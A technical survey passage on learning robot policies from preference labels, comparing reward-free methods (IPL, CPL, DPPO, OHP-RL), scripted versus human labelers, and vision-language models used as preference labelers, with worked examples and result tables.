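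Preference labels on equal-length segments don't fix the reward's zero point, and adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a shift of 0.1 per step adds 10. IPL penalizes the squared implied reward to keep the Q-values from drifting upward. Without the penalty, the score on the hopper's medium-replay dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with a reward network followed by IQL on five Meta-World tasks with scripted labels. With 500 labels, average success was 41% for IPL and 44% for the reward network. The averages were 55% and 46% with 2,000 labels, and 63% and 60% with 4,000. Most of the gap at 2,000 labels comes from one task, Plate Slide, where the reward network dropped to 24%. IPL has about 20% fewer parameters than the reward-network version and less than a tenth as many as Preference Transformer.

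IPL's critic has to fit the labels while the policy is still improving, so the implied reward keeps changing during training. Hejna and Sadigh found that scores often peaked early, and they consider this instability a core limitation.

### Scoring the policy's own actions

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the critic as well. Their method, CPL, changes the assumption about what a labeler judges. Instead of comparing total rewards, the labeler compares how close to optimal the actions were. The *optimal advantage*,

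$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

measures how an action compares with acting optimally from the same state. The negative of this quantity is the *regret*.

The derivation uses SAC's objective, with a weight $\alpha$ on the bonus for random actions. For this objective, the best policy and its value have a known form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\int e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}\,da'}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha \log \int e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}\,da'$$

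The denominator on the left equals $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$, so $\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a\mid s)$$

An action's advantage is therefore its log-probability under the best policy, multiplied by $\alpha$. CPL puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward and trains a policy $\pi$ on the result:

$$\mathcal L = -\log \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t\mid s^+_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t\mid s^+_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^-_t\mid s^-_t)}$$

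The plus signs mark the preferred segment and the minus signs the rejected one. Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning.

Suppose each segment has two steps, $\alpha = 1$, and there is no discounting. The policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the rejected segment's actions 0.8 and 0.5. Adding log probabilities and exponentiating the sum is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the segments score 0.20 and 0.40. The predicted probability of the actual label is $0.20/0.60 = 0.33$, and the loss is 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.6 for the preferred segment and 0.6 and 0.3 for the rejected one, the scores become 0.42 and 0.18. The predicted probability rises to 0.70 and the loss falls to 0.36. Robot actions are usually continuous, so in practice the calculation uses probability densities.

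CPL doesn't have IPL's drift problem because the policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to one, which rules out adding a constant to every action's advantage. A version of CPL that measures log-probabilities relative to a reference policy reduces to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a loss widely used to fine-tune language models, when both segments have one step and start in the same state.

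Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. A program labeled pairs of 64-step segments by regret, which it estimated with an expert SAC agent. In one setting it labeled 10,000 separate pairs, which would take a person 8 to 14 hours at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' labelers. In the other it labeled every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million in total.

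With separate pairs, CPL beat a reward model followed by IQL on five of the six tasks. When the policy used camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks with separate pairs, and CPL led on four tasks and tied on one with the full set. Training from images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 hours for the reward-based method. The preference labels came from the regret model that CPL assumes, so the experiment tests how well CPL works when that assumption is true.

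### Predicting the preference, then moving toward the winner

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPPO, a two-step method that avoids credit assignment within a segment by predicting preferences between whole segments.

The first step trains a transformer to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. Its loss has the usual cross-entropy term and a smoothness term that pushes the prediction toward 50% when the two segments overlap heavily. Without the smoothness term, the transformer could predict a strong preference between two nearly identical segments.

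In the second step, the predictor labels pairs from the unlabeled recordings, and the policy learns to act more like the preferred segment than the rejected one. The distance $d(\pi,\sigma)$ between the policy and a segment is the average distance between the action the policy would take at each step and the recorded action. DPPO maximizes

$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

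With $\lambda = 1$, the score depends only on the difference between the policy's distances to the preferred and rejected segments. A policy at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 scores −0.55, and so does one at 1.2 and 1.5, although the second is farther from both segments. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first policy scores −0.67 and the second −0.94, so a policy scores higher by staying near the recorded segments.

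DPPO's loss is closely related to CPL's. CPL uses the log-probability of each recorded action, which falls with the squared distance from the policy's mean action if the policy outputs a Gaussian of fixed width. DPPO uses the distance without squaring it.

An and colleagues used 100 to 500 human labels per dataset, some from Kim and colleagues' study and some of their own. DPPO averaged 78.8 on six D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 67.8 for Preference Transformer with IQL. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, DPPO averaged 75.7 and Preference Transformer with IQL averaged 48.0, while IQL with the true reward reached only 52.6. An and colleagues suspect that critics work poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. Their results tables don't include a policy that imitates all the pen recordings equally, so it's unclear how much of DPPO's pen score comes from staying close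 to the data.

On two datasets of a robot arm in a kitchen, DPPO averaged 51.0 and Preference Transformer averaged 44.1. Adding DPPO's smoothness term to Preference Transformer raised its average to 49.4, so most of DPPO's lead did not depend on removing the reward model.

DPPO still relies on a learned preference predictor, which can be wrong. DPPO assigns the same label whether the predictor is 51% or 99% confident, whereas SURF discards predictions below a confidence threshold. An et al. acknowledge as a limitation that DPPO does not model label noise.

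### Where a reward model still won

All three methods have results on four D4RL datasets with human labels from Kim and colleagues. Each pair of columns in this table compares a method with a reward-based alternative from the same study. The alternative is an ordinary reward network for IPL and Preference Transformer for CPL and DPPO. All three alternatives use IQL.

| Dataset | IPL | Reward network | CPL | Preference Transformer | DPPO | Preference Transformer |
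|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.6 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 59.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 74.5 | 103.0 | 109.1 | 86.7 | 107.2 | 67.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 59.9 | 68.8 | 48.3 | 76.6 | 50.9 | 43.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.5 | 109.1 | 109.2 | 110.2 | 108.6 | 109.8 |

The replay datasets are more informative than the medium-expert ones, where good recordings can make up for poor labels. On the walker's replay data, reward models beat IPL by 9 points and CPL by 28. DPPO led there, but it was compared with a version of Preference Transformer whose runs varied by 40 points, and both methods had only 100 of the 500 labels. On the hopper's replay data, Preference Transformer scored 59.7 in An and colleagues' runs and 78.9 in Hejna and colleagues' table. DPPO scored 73.2, which is above the first figure but below the second.

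Hejna and Sadigh also tested IPL on four datasets of an arm lifting a cube or moving a can. Averaged over all eight datasets, the reward network scored 83.7 and IPL 79.2. They report that IPL did as well or better on six of the eight, which is true if scores within 5% count as equal. IPL varied less across runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2.

CPL and DPPO both needed a preference predictor on these datasets because 100 to 500 labels were too few to train a policy directly. They do not assign a reward to each step, but they still depend on a learned model of the labeler.

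### Total reward or closeness to the best action

The total-reward and regret models can give opposite predictions. Suppose a robot can move one meter per step, and its reward at each step is minus its distance from a goal. In clip A, it stands still one meter from the goal for two steps, so its total reward is −2. In clip B, it starts five meters away and heads straight for the goal, so its rewards are −5 and −4, for a total of −9. The total-reward model predicts a 99.9% probability that a labeler prefers clip A.

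Clip B contains no mistakes, so its total advantage is 0. In clip A, each step the robot stands still delays its arrival and lowers its return by one point, so the total advantage is −2. Under the regret model, the labeler prefers clip B with 88% probability.

Hejna and colleagues argue for regret with an even simpler case. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, a clip of a robot walking toward it and a clip of one walking away both have a total reward of zero. The total-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, though most would presumably choose the first.

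However, the regret model requires more of the labeler. *SP3O* (2026) points out that it assumes people know or can estimate the optimal advantage. That seems plausible for a robot crossing a room, but less so for a robot hand with 24 joints. *SP3O* proposes an intermediate model, in which the labeler only needs to understand what tends to happen under the policy being judged.

There is little evidence on whether real people judge robot behavior by regret or by total reward. Hejna and colleagues rely on a 2022 study by Knox and others for the claim that people judge regret, and their own results with human labels are mixed. They suggest that CPL did badly on the walker's replay data because one person had labeled it by preplanned rules, but they did not test this. Labeling instructions probably affect which model fits. An and colleagues labeled their half-cheetah clips by which robot moved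 farther forward, then by which staggered less, which is close to judging total reward.

Using the wrong model of how people judge may also do less harm than it seems. If people judge regret but a reward model assumes they judge total reward, the model learns something like the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that, under their objective, this reward has the same best policy as the true one. The proof assumes a perfect fit, so it doesn't cover a reward model trained on a few hundred labels. An advantage is also less reusable than a reward because it depends on how the robot and its surroundings behave, so it may stop being accurate when the same task moves to a different arm.

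### Actions missing from the comparisons

CPL's loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to actions in the labeled segments. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where the labels compare only the first two and each is preferred half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 reaches the minimum loss of 0.69, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the unlabeled third action.

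To address this, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a method adapted from DPPO. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so minimizing the loss favors the first policy, which keeps to the recorded actions. Hejna and colleagues also tried training the policy to imitate the data first, which improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

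This keeps the policy near the data, but it doesn't show whether an action missing from the data is good. The two clips in a comparison also usually pass through different states, so the label can discourage an action in the rejected clip without showing what the robot should have done in that state. A reward model can't reliably score unfamiliar actions either, but when the robot can practice, as in PEBBLE, it can try those actions and the labeler can compare clips of the results.

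### Interventions as comparisons

When a person takes over from a robot, their action can be compared with the one the robot was about to take in the same state. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the robot's action as the rejected action $a_w$ and the person's as the preferred action $a_p$, and uses the pairs to train a physical Franka arm.

Unlike CPL, OHP-RL keeps a task reward, which is 1 when an image classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. An off-policy algorithm similar to SAC learns from this reward, using both the robot's actions and the person's. The comparisons add a second loss for the policy:

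$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} = \mathbb E\big[\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\big)\big]$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the action that the current policy takes in state $s$. The loss pulls it toward the person's action and away from the rejected one. The *gate* $\beta(s)$ is a small network with outputs between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly this loss applies. In states where a person intervened, its training target is

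$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a))}}$$

In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate toward 0. If the critic gives the person's action 0.8 and the policy's action 0.3, the target is 0.62. Once the critic rates the two actions equally, the target falls to 0.5. With rewards of only 0 or 1, and ignoring SAC's bonus for randomness, Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73.

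Mo and colleagues compared OHP-RL with five other ways of learning from interventions. These are the success rates without human help for OHP-RL and for three of the alternatives:

| Task | OHP-RL | SILRI | HIL-SERL | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 6% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 4% |

SILRI imitates the person's corrections with a separate policy, HIL-SERL uses them mainly as extra experience for the critic, and HACO ignores the task reward. OHP-RL has a clear lead only on the ball task. SILRI came within two percentage points of it on the sandbag task, though Mo and colleagues describe that lead as substantial too.

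On the bell task, removing the reinforcement learning objective cut success from 100% to 34%, so the comparisons alone were not enough. With a constant gate of 0.5, the policy reached 76% success. When the gate was trained toward 0.5 instead of the critic-based target, the policy still reached 100%, but the robot took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Letting the gate vary between states seems to have mattered more than the exact target.

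OHP-RL's advantage over imitation was clearest when the interventions were poor guides to the task. In one sandbag test, the operator only moved the arm away from unsafe regions, not toward the desired path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Both methods still need someone to watch the robot and steer it with a 3D mouse, and OHP-RL also starts from a small set of successful demonstrations. People can compare two clips without steering the robot or providing demonstrations.

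## Scripted teachers compared with real people

Most benchmark scores in this field come from scripted teachers. A method that learns well from a scripted teacher may still learn badly from people, who make mistakes and often judge by something other than total reward. Researchers have tested this by programming scripted teachers to make mistakes and, less often, by training the same method on both scripted and human labels.

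### A program that makes mistakes

For each pair of segments, the teacher in B-Pref goes through four steps:

1. If both segments earn less than a threshold, skip the pair.
2. If their totals differ by less than a threshold, answer "equal".
3. Otherwise, choose a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. Flip the answer with probability $\epsilon$.

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\big)}$$

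Here $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the two segments' ground-truth rewards at step $t$, and $H$ is the segment length. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is, from picking at random when $\beta = 0$ to always picking the segment with the higher total as $\beta \to \infty$. When the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, the teacher is short-sighted because earlier steps count for less.

Lee and colleagues change one setting of the scripted teacher at a time. The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step counts less than a hundredth as much as the last. The random teacher has $\beta = 1$, so it picks the better segment 73% of the time when that segment's total reward is higher by 1 and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. Its mistakes are mostly on close pairs. The careless teacher flips 10% of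 its answers, no matter how obvious the right answer is.

The same $\beta$ can give a teacher quite different error rates on different tasks. If a task's rewards are ten times as large, a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 10, and the random teacher gets that pair wrong about once in 22,000 answers.

The thresholds for skipping and ties are each a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment, so they rise as the robot improves. If the policy earns a reward of 600 over a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step segment earns 30 and the threshold is 3. Segments that earn 31 and 29 then count as a tie, and the skipping teacher skips any pair in which both earn less than 3.

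Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with these teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods often did poorly with the random and careless teachers, which give wrong answers. They learned fairly efficiently from the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, which give less detailed answers but no wrong ones. Lee and colleagues show the sizes of these effects in charts without giving numbers, and they do not mention the short-sighted teacher in their discussion.

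Letting labelers answer "equal" also seems to make close pairs less of a problem. On the quadruped with 2,000 labels, selecting pairs by disagreement or entropy drew more "equal" answers than selecting them at random, but still led to higher returns. Mu and colleagues' concern about close pairs therefore applies mainly to labelers who guess instead of answering "equal".

No people took part in B-Pref, so its 10% error rate and its discount of 0.9 are assumptions about human labelers. Lee and colleagues say that each simulated fault on its own may not match how people behave, and that other researchers can combine several.

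### Allowing for wrong labels

A reward model can be trained to allow for some mistakes in its labels. Lee and colleagues tried *label smoothing*, which lowers the certainty of a label from 100% to 95%. It hardly helped PEBBLE on the walker with 500 labels from the careless teacher.

They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, but that earlier correction leaves the label alone and changes the prediction, assuming that the labeler answers at random 10% of the time. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to the first segment being better, and the label wrongly names the second. The gradient that pulls the two scores toward the wrong answer has magnitude 0.99 with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with smoothing, and 0.15 with the random-answer assumption.

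Smoothing also limits how confident the model becomes about correct labels, because the smoothed loss is lowest when the lead is 2.9. The random-answer assumption doesn't impose this limit, but it offers little protection against wrong labels early in training. When the model gives each answer a 50% probability, a wrong label still produces a gradient of 0.45, compared with 0.5 without the assumption.

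A program could go further and discard any label to which the model assigns a very low probability. This has the same weakness as SURF's pseudo-labels, because a confident model may be wrong, and the program would then discard the labels that could correct it.

### Contractors against a program

Contractors did most of the labeling for Christiano and colleagues. They did not know the simulated robots or the algorithm, and they received one or two sentences of instructions for each task. One of the researchers did the labeling for two of the eight robot tasks, the reacher and the cheetah, because time was short.

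On the four-legged ant, human labels did clearly better than the scripted teacher's. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which proved a useful hint. The benchmark reward already includes a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that helped less. The comparison includes only one run with human labels. On the hopper, one contractor departed from the labeling schedule, which made progress irregular.

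"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 5,500 human labels with synthetic ones on seven Atari games. On most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels, 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from labeling errors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, or an uneven labeling pace, which may have concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations. They did not test these causes separately.

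Results with human labels varied by game. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score with ordinary reinforcement learning. Random play rarely overtakes another car, so the true score gives little guidance at first, but people rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

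### The best method depends on who answers

Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on human labels and on scripted labels for the same 12 datasets. The human labels came from the researchers themselves, who compared three-second clips. Each row of this table averages four datasets and eight runs per dataset:

| Tasks | Labels | Current step only | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
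| Ant in a maze | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Ant in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopper and walker | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hopper and walker | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

On the hopper and walker, the LSTM scores highest with scripted labels, and Preference Transformer does no better than the ordinary network. With human labels, Preference Transformer leads the ordinary network by 21 points on these tasks. Over all 12 datasets, Preference Transformer averages 69 with either kind of label, while the ordinary network falls from 61 with scripted labels to 52 with human labels, and the LSTM falls from 66 to 55.

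A plausible reason is that the program adds up rewards that depend only on the current step. The ordinary network is built on the same assumption, so scripted labels suit it unusually well.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks in the table, because nearly all of it comes from the two hopper datasets. On the hopper's replay data, the ordinary network scored 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human ones. But when Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with an ordinary reward network, the ordinary network scored 70 with human labels on the same dataset. Averaged over the hopper and walker datasets, their ordinary network scored 88 with human labels, while Kim and colleagues' scored 80 with scripted ones. Differences between implementations can therefore be as large as the apparent difference between human and scripted labels.

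The table of full results also appears to contain a copying error. The LSTM and Preference Transformer have the same score, 66.13 ± 3.36, with scripted labels on one maze, and Preference Transformer's average does not match its entries. The discrepancy is about half a point, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The maze results have a more serious problem. An and colleagues left these tasks out of their study because the recordings are designed for a new random goal in each episode, while the test environment always uses the same one. When they made the test goals random too, the average score of IQL trained on the true reward fell from 61 to 7. The maze scores for both kinds of label therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the recordings and the test.

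An and colleagues also tried both kinds of label with DPPO, which learns without a reward model. DPPO and Preference Transformer with IQL did about as well with scripted labels as with human ones, but Preference Transformer with CQL did much worse with scripted labels. It came last with both kinds of label, and the order of the three methods stayed the same, but the gap between them changed. An and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable, and include the scripted results only for reference.

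It is uncertain even whether scripted or human labels work better. In testing VOTP, Luu and colleagues switched to human labels for the hopper's replay data because scripted labels did not work there for any baseline, even in large numbers. On the same dataset, Kim and colleagues had found that all three of their reward models did better with scripted labels. VOTP's average locomotion score therefore mixes results from both kinds of label.

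### What the program fails to see

To find out why the results differed, Kim and colleagues measured how often the human and scripted labels agreed. Their chart shows high rates of disagreement on all their tasks. In one pair of clips, the program preferred an ant that had flipped onto its back because it was closer to the goal, while the person preferred the ant that was still on its feet. In a pair of walker clips, the program ignored a fall.

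Some of this disagreement follows from the written instructions. Labelers were told to put the ant's progress toward the goal first, but to mark down an ant that was falling or heading the wrong way, even if it was closer. For the walker, they were told to mark down a robot that was about to fall or was walking on one leg, even if it had traveled farther. The benchmark's reward has no term for a one-legged gait, so a person who followed the instructions had to disagree with the scripted teacher on such clips.

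An and colleagues gave labelers similar rules for the simulated kitchen. Labelers were to prefer the attempt that completed more of the required jobs in order. If the attempts tied, they were to prefer the one that did fewer irrelevant jobs, and if they still tied, the one already working on another required job. A program could apply most of these rules. Although people watched the clips and labeled them, such labels provide little evidence of what people prefer when nobody has told them what to look for.

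Scoring the final policies is also difficult. Both studies use the benchmark reward, which gives a policy no credit for learning to avoid something the reward ignores. Kim and colleagues therefore also had people judge the policies in the mazes. The evaluators, again the researchers, compared 40 sets of anonymous pairs, skipping pairs in which both robots failed. They preferred the policies trained with Preference Transformer to those trained with either alternative.

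### Errors that depend on the clip

The careless teacher in B-Pref is equally likely to err on any pair. The disagreements Kim and colleagues describe cluster around particular events, such as a flip or a fall, and this clustering matters more than the overall error rate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs compare an upright ant with one that is on its back but nearer the goal. A labeler who flips 10% of answers at random gets about 10 of those 100 pairs wrong, so the reward model still learns from the other 90 that flipping over is bad. A labeler who always picks the ant nearer the goal gets all 100 wrong. If this labeler answers the other 900 pairs correctly, the error rate is also 10%, but the model learns the opposite of what the person wanted.

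Collecting more labels helps when labeling errors are random. If a labeler flips 10% of answers, a reward model that fits them perfectly predicts a 90% preference for the better segment, which corresponds to a lead of $\log 9 = 2.2$ in summed predicted reward. At an error rate of 40%, the lead shrinks to 0.41 but still has the right sign. The higher error rate does require more answers. Ten independent answers to the same question give a correct majority 99.8% of the time at a 10% error rate, but only 63% of the time at 40%. More labels don't correct errors that depend on what the clip shows, because each additional label repeats them.

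Tests that flip labels at random, such as those of LiRE and SARA, measure how well a method tolerates random errors, which are easier to handle than systematic ones. They do not show how the method would cope with a labeler who consistently overlooks falls.

The random-answer assumption doesn't help with consistent mistakes either. It reduces the influence of a label that contradicts a confident model, but a model trained on these mistakes learns to predict them, so the labels don't contradict it.

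### Who the people are

Kim and colleagues did their own labeling, arguing that robot control needs expert feedback and that crowdsourced labels can be noisy. They leave a test with crowd workers to future work. Christiano and colleagues did use outsiders, and their results suggest that short instructions are enough for simple movements, though this can take up to twice as many labels.

Several other groups have reused those labels, in studies that include IPL, CPL, and papers by An and colleagues and by Luu and colleagues. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because they all share any quirks in how one small team judged the clips.

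Taranovic and colleagues, Shin and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues each recruited five to ten people. Samples of this size can show that a method works with someone other than its inventors, but they are too small to reveal much about how often ordinary people disagree or what they disagree about.

Pooling answers from several people hides their disagreements. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer a robot to carry a cup quickly and 30% prefer it to go slowly. A single reward model fitted to all their answers assigns the fast clip a reward $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ higher than the slow one. This gap correctly reflects the split, but a policy that maximizes the reward always moves quickly, even though 30% of labelers prefer otherwise. One labeler who always wants speed but chooses the wrong clip by mistake 30% of the time would produce the same reward model, so distinguishing the two cases requires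 a record of who gave each answer.

Physical robots often have no ground-truth reward for a program to use, so people have to provide the labels. Luu and colleagues had a human teacher compare clips of a Sawyer arm, with five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the banana and seven of ten with the drawer. An ordinary reward model trained on the same labels succeeded in five of ten on each task, and plain imitation succeeded in two of ten with the banana and four of ten with the drawer. With ten attempts per method, a lead of two or three successes could be chance.

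## Vision-language models as labelers

When a task has no ground-truth reward, a vision-language model (VLM) can make the preference comparisons in place of a person. An engineer describes the goal in a sentence, and the VLM picks which of two images is closer to it. These labels take almost no human time, but the reward learned from them includes the VLM's mistakes.

### Two images and a sentence

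Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced PEBBLE's teacher with a VLM. As the robot practices, the program stores camera images of what it does. At regular intervals, it then does the following:

1. It draws two of these images at random.
2. It sends both to the VLM with the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and asks what each image shows and whether they differ in achieving the goal. The VLM replies in free text.
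3. It sends that text back and asks for a single answer: the first image, the second, or neither.
4. It discards the pairs answered "neither" and trains the reward model on the rest.
5. It relabels the replay buffer with the new reward, as PEBBLE does.

Each segment is a single image, so the Bradley–Terry formula compares just two rewards. Only the goal sentence in the prompt changes from task to task. Having the model write its analysis before giving a label seems to help, because asking for the label directly lowered performance on three of the four tasks tested.

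A VLM can also score one image at a time. Wang and colleagues asked for scores between 0 and 1 and fitted a reward model to them. On the drawer task, most scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to output 0 everywhere. If one drawer is open 2 cm and another 4 cm, a score of 0 for both is reasonable, but the second is still closer to the goal. A VLM's scores can also drift between separate queries, as people's do, whereas a comparison shows it both images in the same query.

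*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, claiming that its method, ERL-VLM, uses VLM feedback more effectively by asking for ratings instead of comparisons. One possible reason is that RL-VLM-F gets no information from a pair when the VLM answers "neither", while two ratings would still show whether both attempts were good or both were bad. Whether ratings or comparisons work better may therefore depend on how often the VLM can tell two attempts apart.

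### Results on seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on balancing a pole, three Meta-World tasks, and three tasks with soft materials or liquid: folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water. They ran each method five times. On every task, RL-VLM-F did better than raw VLM scores and rewards based on the similarity between an image and the goal sentence. It matched or beat labels from the ground-truth reward on every task except folding the cloth.

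Each Meta-World task allowed up to 20,000 queries, which would take a person 17 to 28 hours at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' labelers. The test conditions also favored the VLM because Wang and colleagues started the gripper near the object, moved the camera to show the object clearly, and made the robot transparent in the Meta-World images. With a physical robot, software would have to remove the arm from each image.

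They sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress between the two images, then measured label accuracy against the benchmark reward. As the difference grew, the share of correct answers generally rose, and the shares of wrong and undecided answers fell. Correct answers outnumbered wrong ones on every task. The results appear as bar charts without percentages, so there is no single accuracy figure.

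On the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, RL-VLM-F outperformed training on ground-truth labels. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task does not require. If so, some of the VLM's answers that were counted as wrong on this task may have been sensible.

### Scoring functions from several language models

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses language models without images. Each model receives a task description and an outline of the simulator's code, and writes a function that scores a whole trajectory. The functions differ in what they measure and how they weight it, and PrefCLM combines their scores using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for pooling uncertain evidence.

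For each function, the program divides each clip's score by the sum of the two scores to get shares $p_0$ and $p_1$. It assigns a belief of $0.3\,(1-|p_0-p_1|)$ to "undecided" and splits the rest between the clips in proportion to their shares. It then multiplies the beliefs from different functions together, drops combinations of contradictory beliefs, and rescales what remains.

Suppose one function gives two clips scores of 9 and 1, and two other functions each give them 4.5 and 5.5. A majority vote picks the second clip, but Dempster–Shafer theory gives the first clip a belief of 0.82 and the second 0.17, because the two functions that favor the second clip score it only slightly higher. This method gives more influence to functions with lopsided scores, which are not necessarily more accurate.

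With ten functions from GPT-4o, PrefCLM did about as well as scripted teachers on most of six simulated tasks and better on two. It also beat majority voting on both tasks where the researchers compared them. Results improved as the number of functions increased from one to three to ten, but 20 functions did almost no better than ten, as one would expect if functions from the same language model share some mistakes.

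The user study had ten participants, all staff or students at one university, and used a Kinova arm that brought a spoon to the person's mouth. The researchers first trained a basic feeding policy in simulation. Each participant described what they wanted, then watched the arm at three points during further training and commented on it, for example asking for a more curved path. The language models rewrote their scoring functions after each round of comments.

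Participants then tried the basic policy, one tuned by PrefCLM, and one tuned by a method that relies on a single language model, without knowing which was which. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated PrefCLM's policy significantly higher than the single-model policy for satisfaction and personalization. Both tuned policies scored higher on satisfaction than the basic one.

The study shows that spoken comments can change a robot's behavior in ways people like. Nobody asked the participants to compare clips, so the study doesn't show whether the language models' labels match the choices participants would have made.

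### Longer clips and ranked lists

A single image can't show speed or hesitation. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes later methods that draw the robot's path onto the final image. The paper itself moves from pairs to ranked lists, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best clip out of all of them, then the best of those left. If three clips have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

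$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$$

As in LiRE's lists, one misjudged clip can make several of the implied pairwise labels wrong.

*PRIMT* shows the VLM a sequence of key moments, including frames where the robot nearly stops or abruptly changes its motion. A language model separately receives the robot's positions and actions as text. PRIMT queries each model several times with the clips in shuffled order and takes a majority vote. It then computes a confidence score by averaging the model's mean reported confidence and the share of answers that agree with the majority. If four of five answers agree and the mean reported confidence is 0.9, the score is 0.85.

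When its VLM and language model disagree, PRIMT gives more weight to the VLM if the clips look different and to the language model if their motion differs in smoothness. If both models have low confidence, PRIMT records no preference. PRIMT outperformed RL-VLM-F on all eight of its simulated tasks, but it also generates extra trajectories for training, so better labels explain only part of the gain. Giving one model all the images and text together worked poorly.

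Another option is to ask the VLM about one step of a task at a time. A question about the grasp can distinguish an attempt that picks up a cup and drops it from one that never reaches the cup, even though both fail. Torne and colleagues mention GRAPE as a method that queries VLMs about substeps, and it uses the answers to fine-tune pretrained robot policies.

### Where the labels go wrong

*PRIMT* shows several kinds of error that GPT-4o made when judging attempts to open a simulated door. In one pair, both attempts failed and their images looked alike. GPT-4o gave no preference, although only one arm had moved steadily toward the handle. In another pair, both attempts succeeded, and GPT-4o missed a brief hesitation and backward drift in one of them.

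The language model made different mistakes. It rated two attempts equally even though one gripper had closed on the hinge side of the door instead of the handle, and it judged both attempts successful in a pair where only one had opened the door. The differences were visible in the images, although the coordinates looked similar.

Contact and force are harder to judge because they may not be visible in either form. A gripper that barely holds a cup can look the same as one that holds it firmly, until the cup slips. More frames would not reveal the difference, although force readings might. The arm can also hide the contact point, a problem RL-VLM-F avoided in its tests by using a transparent robot.

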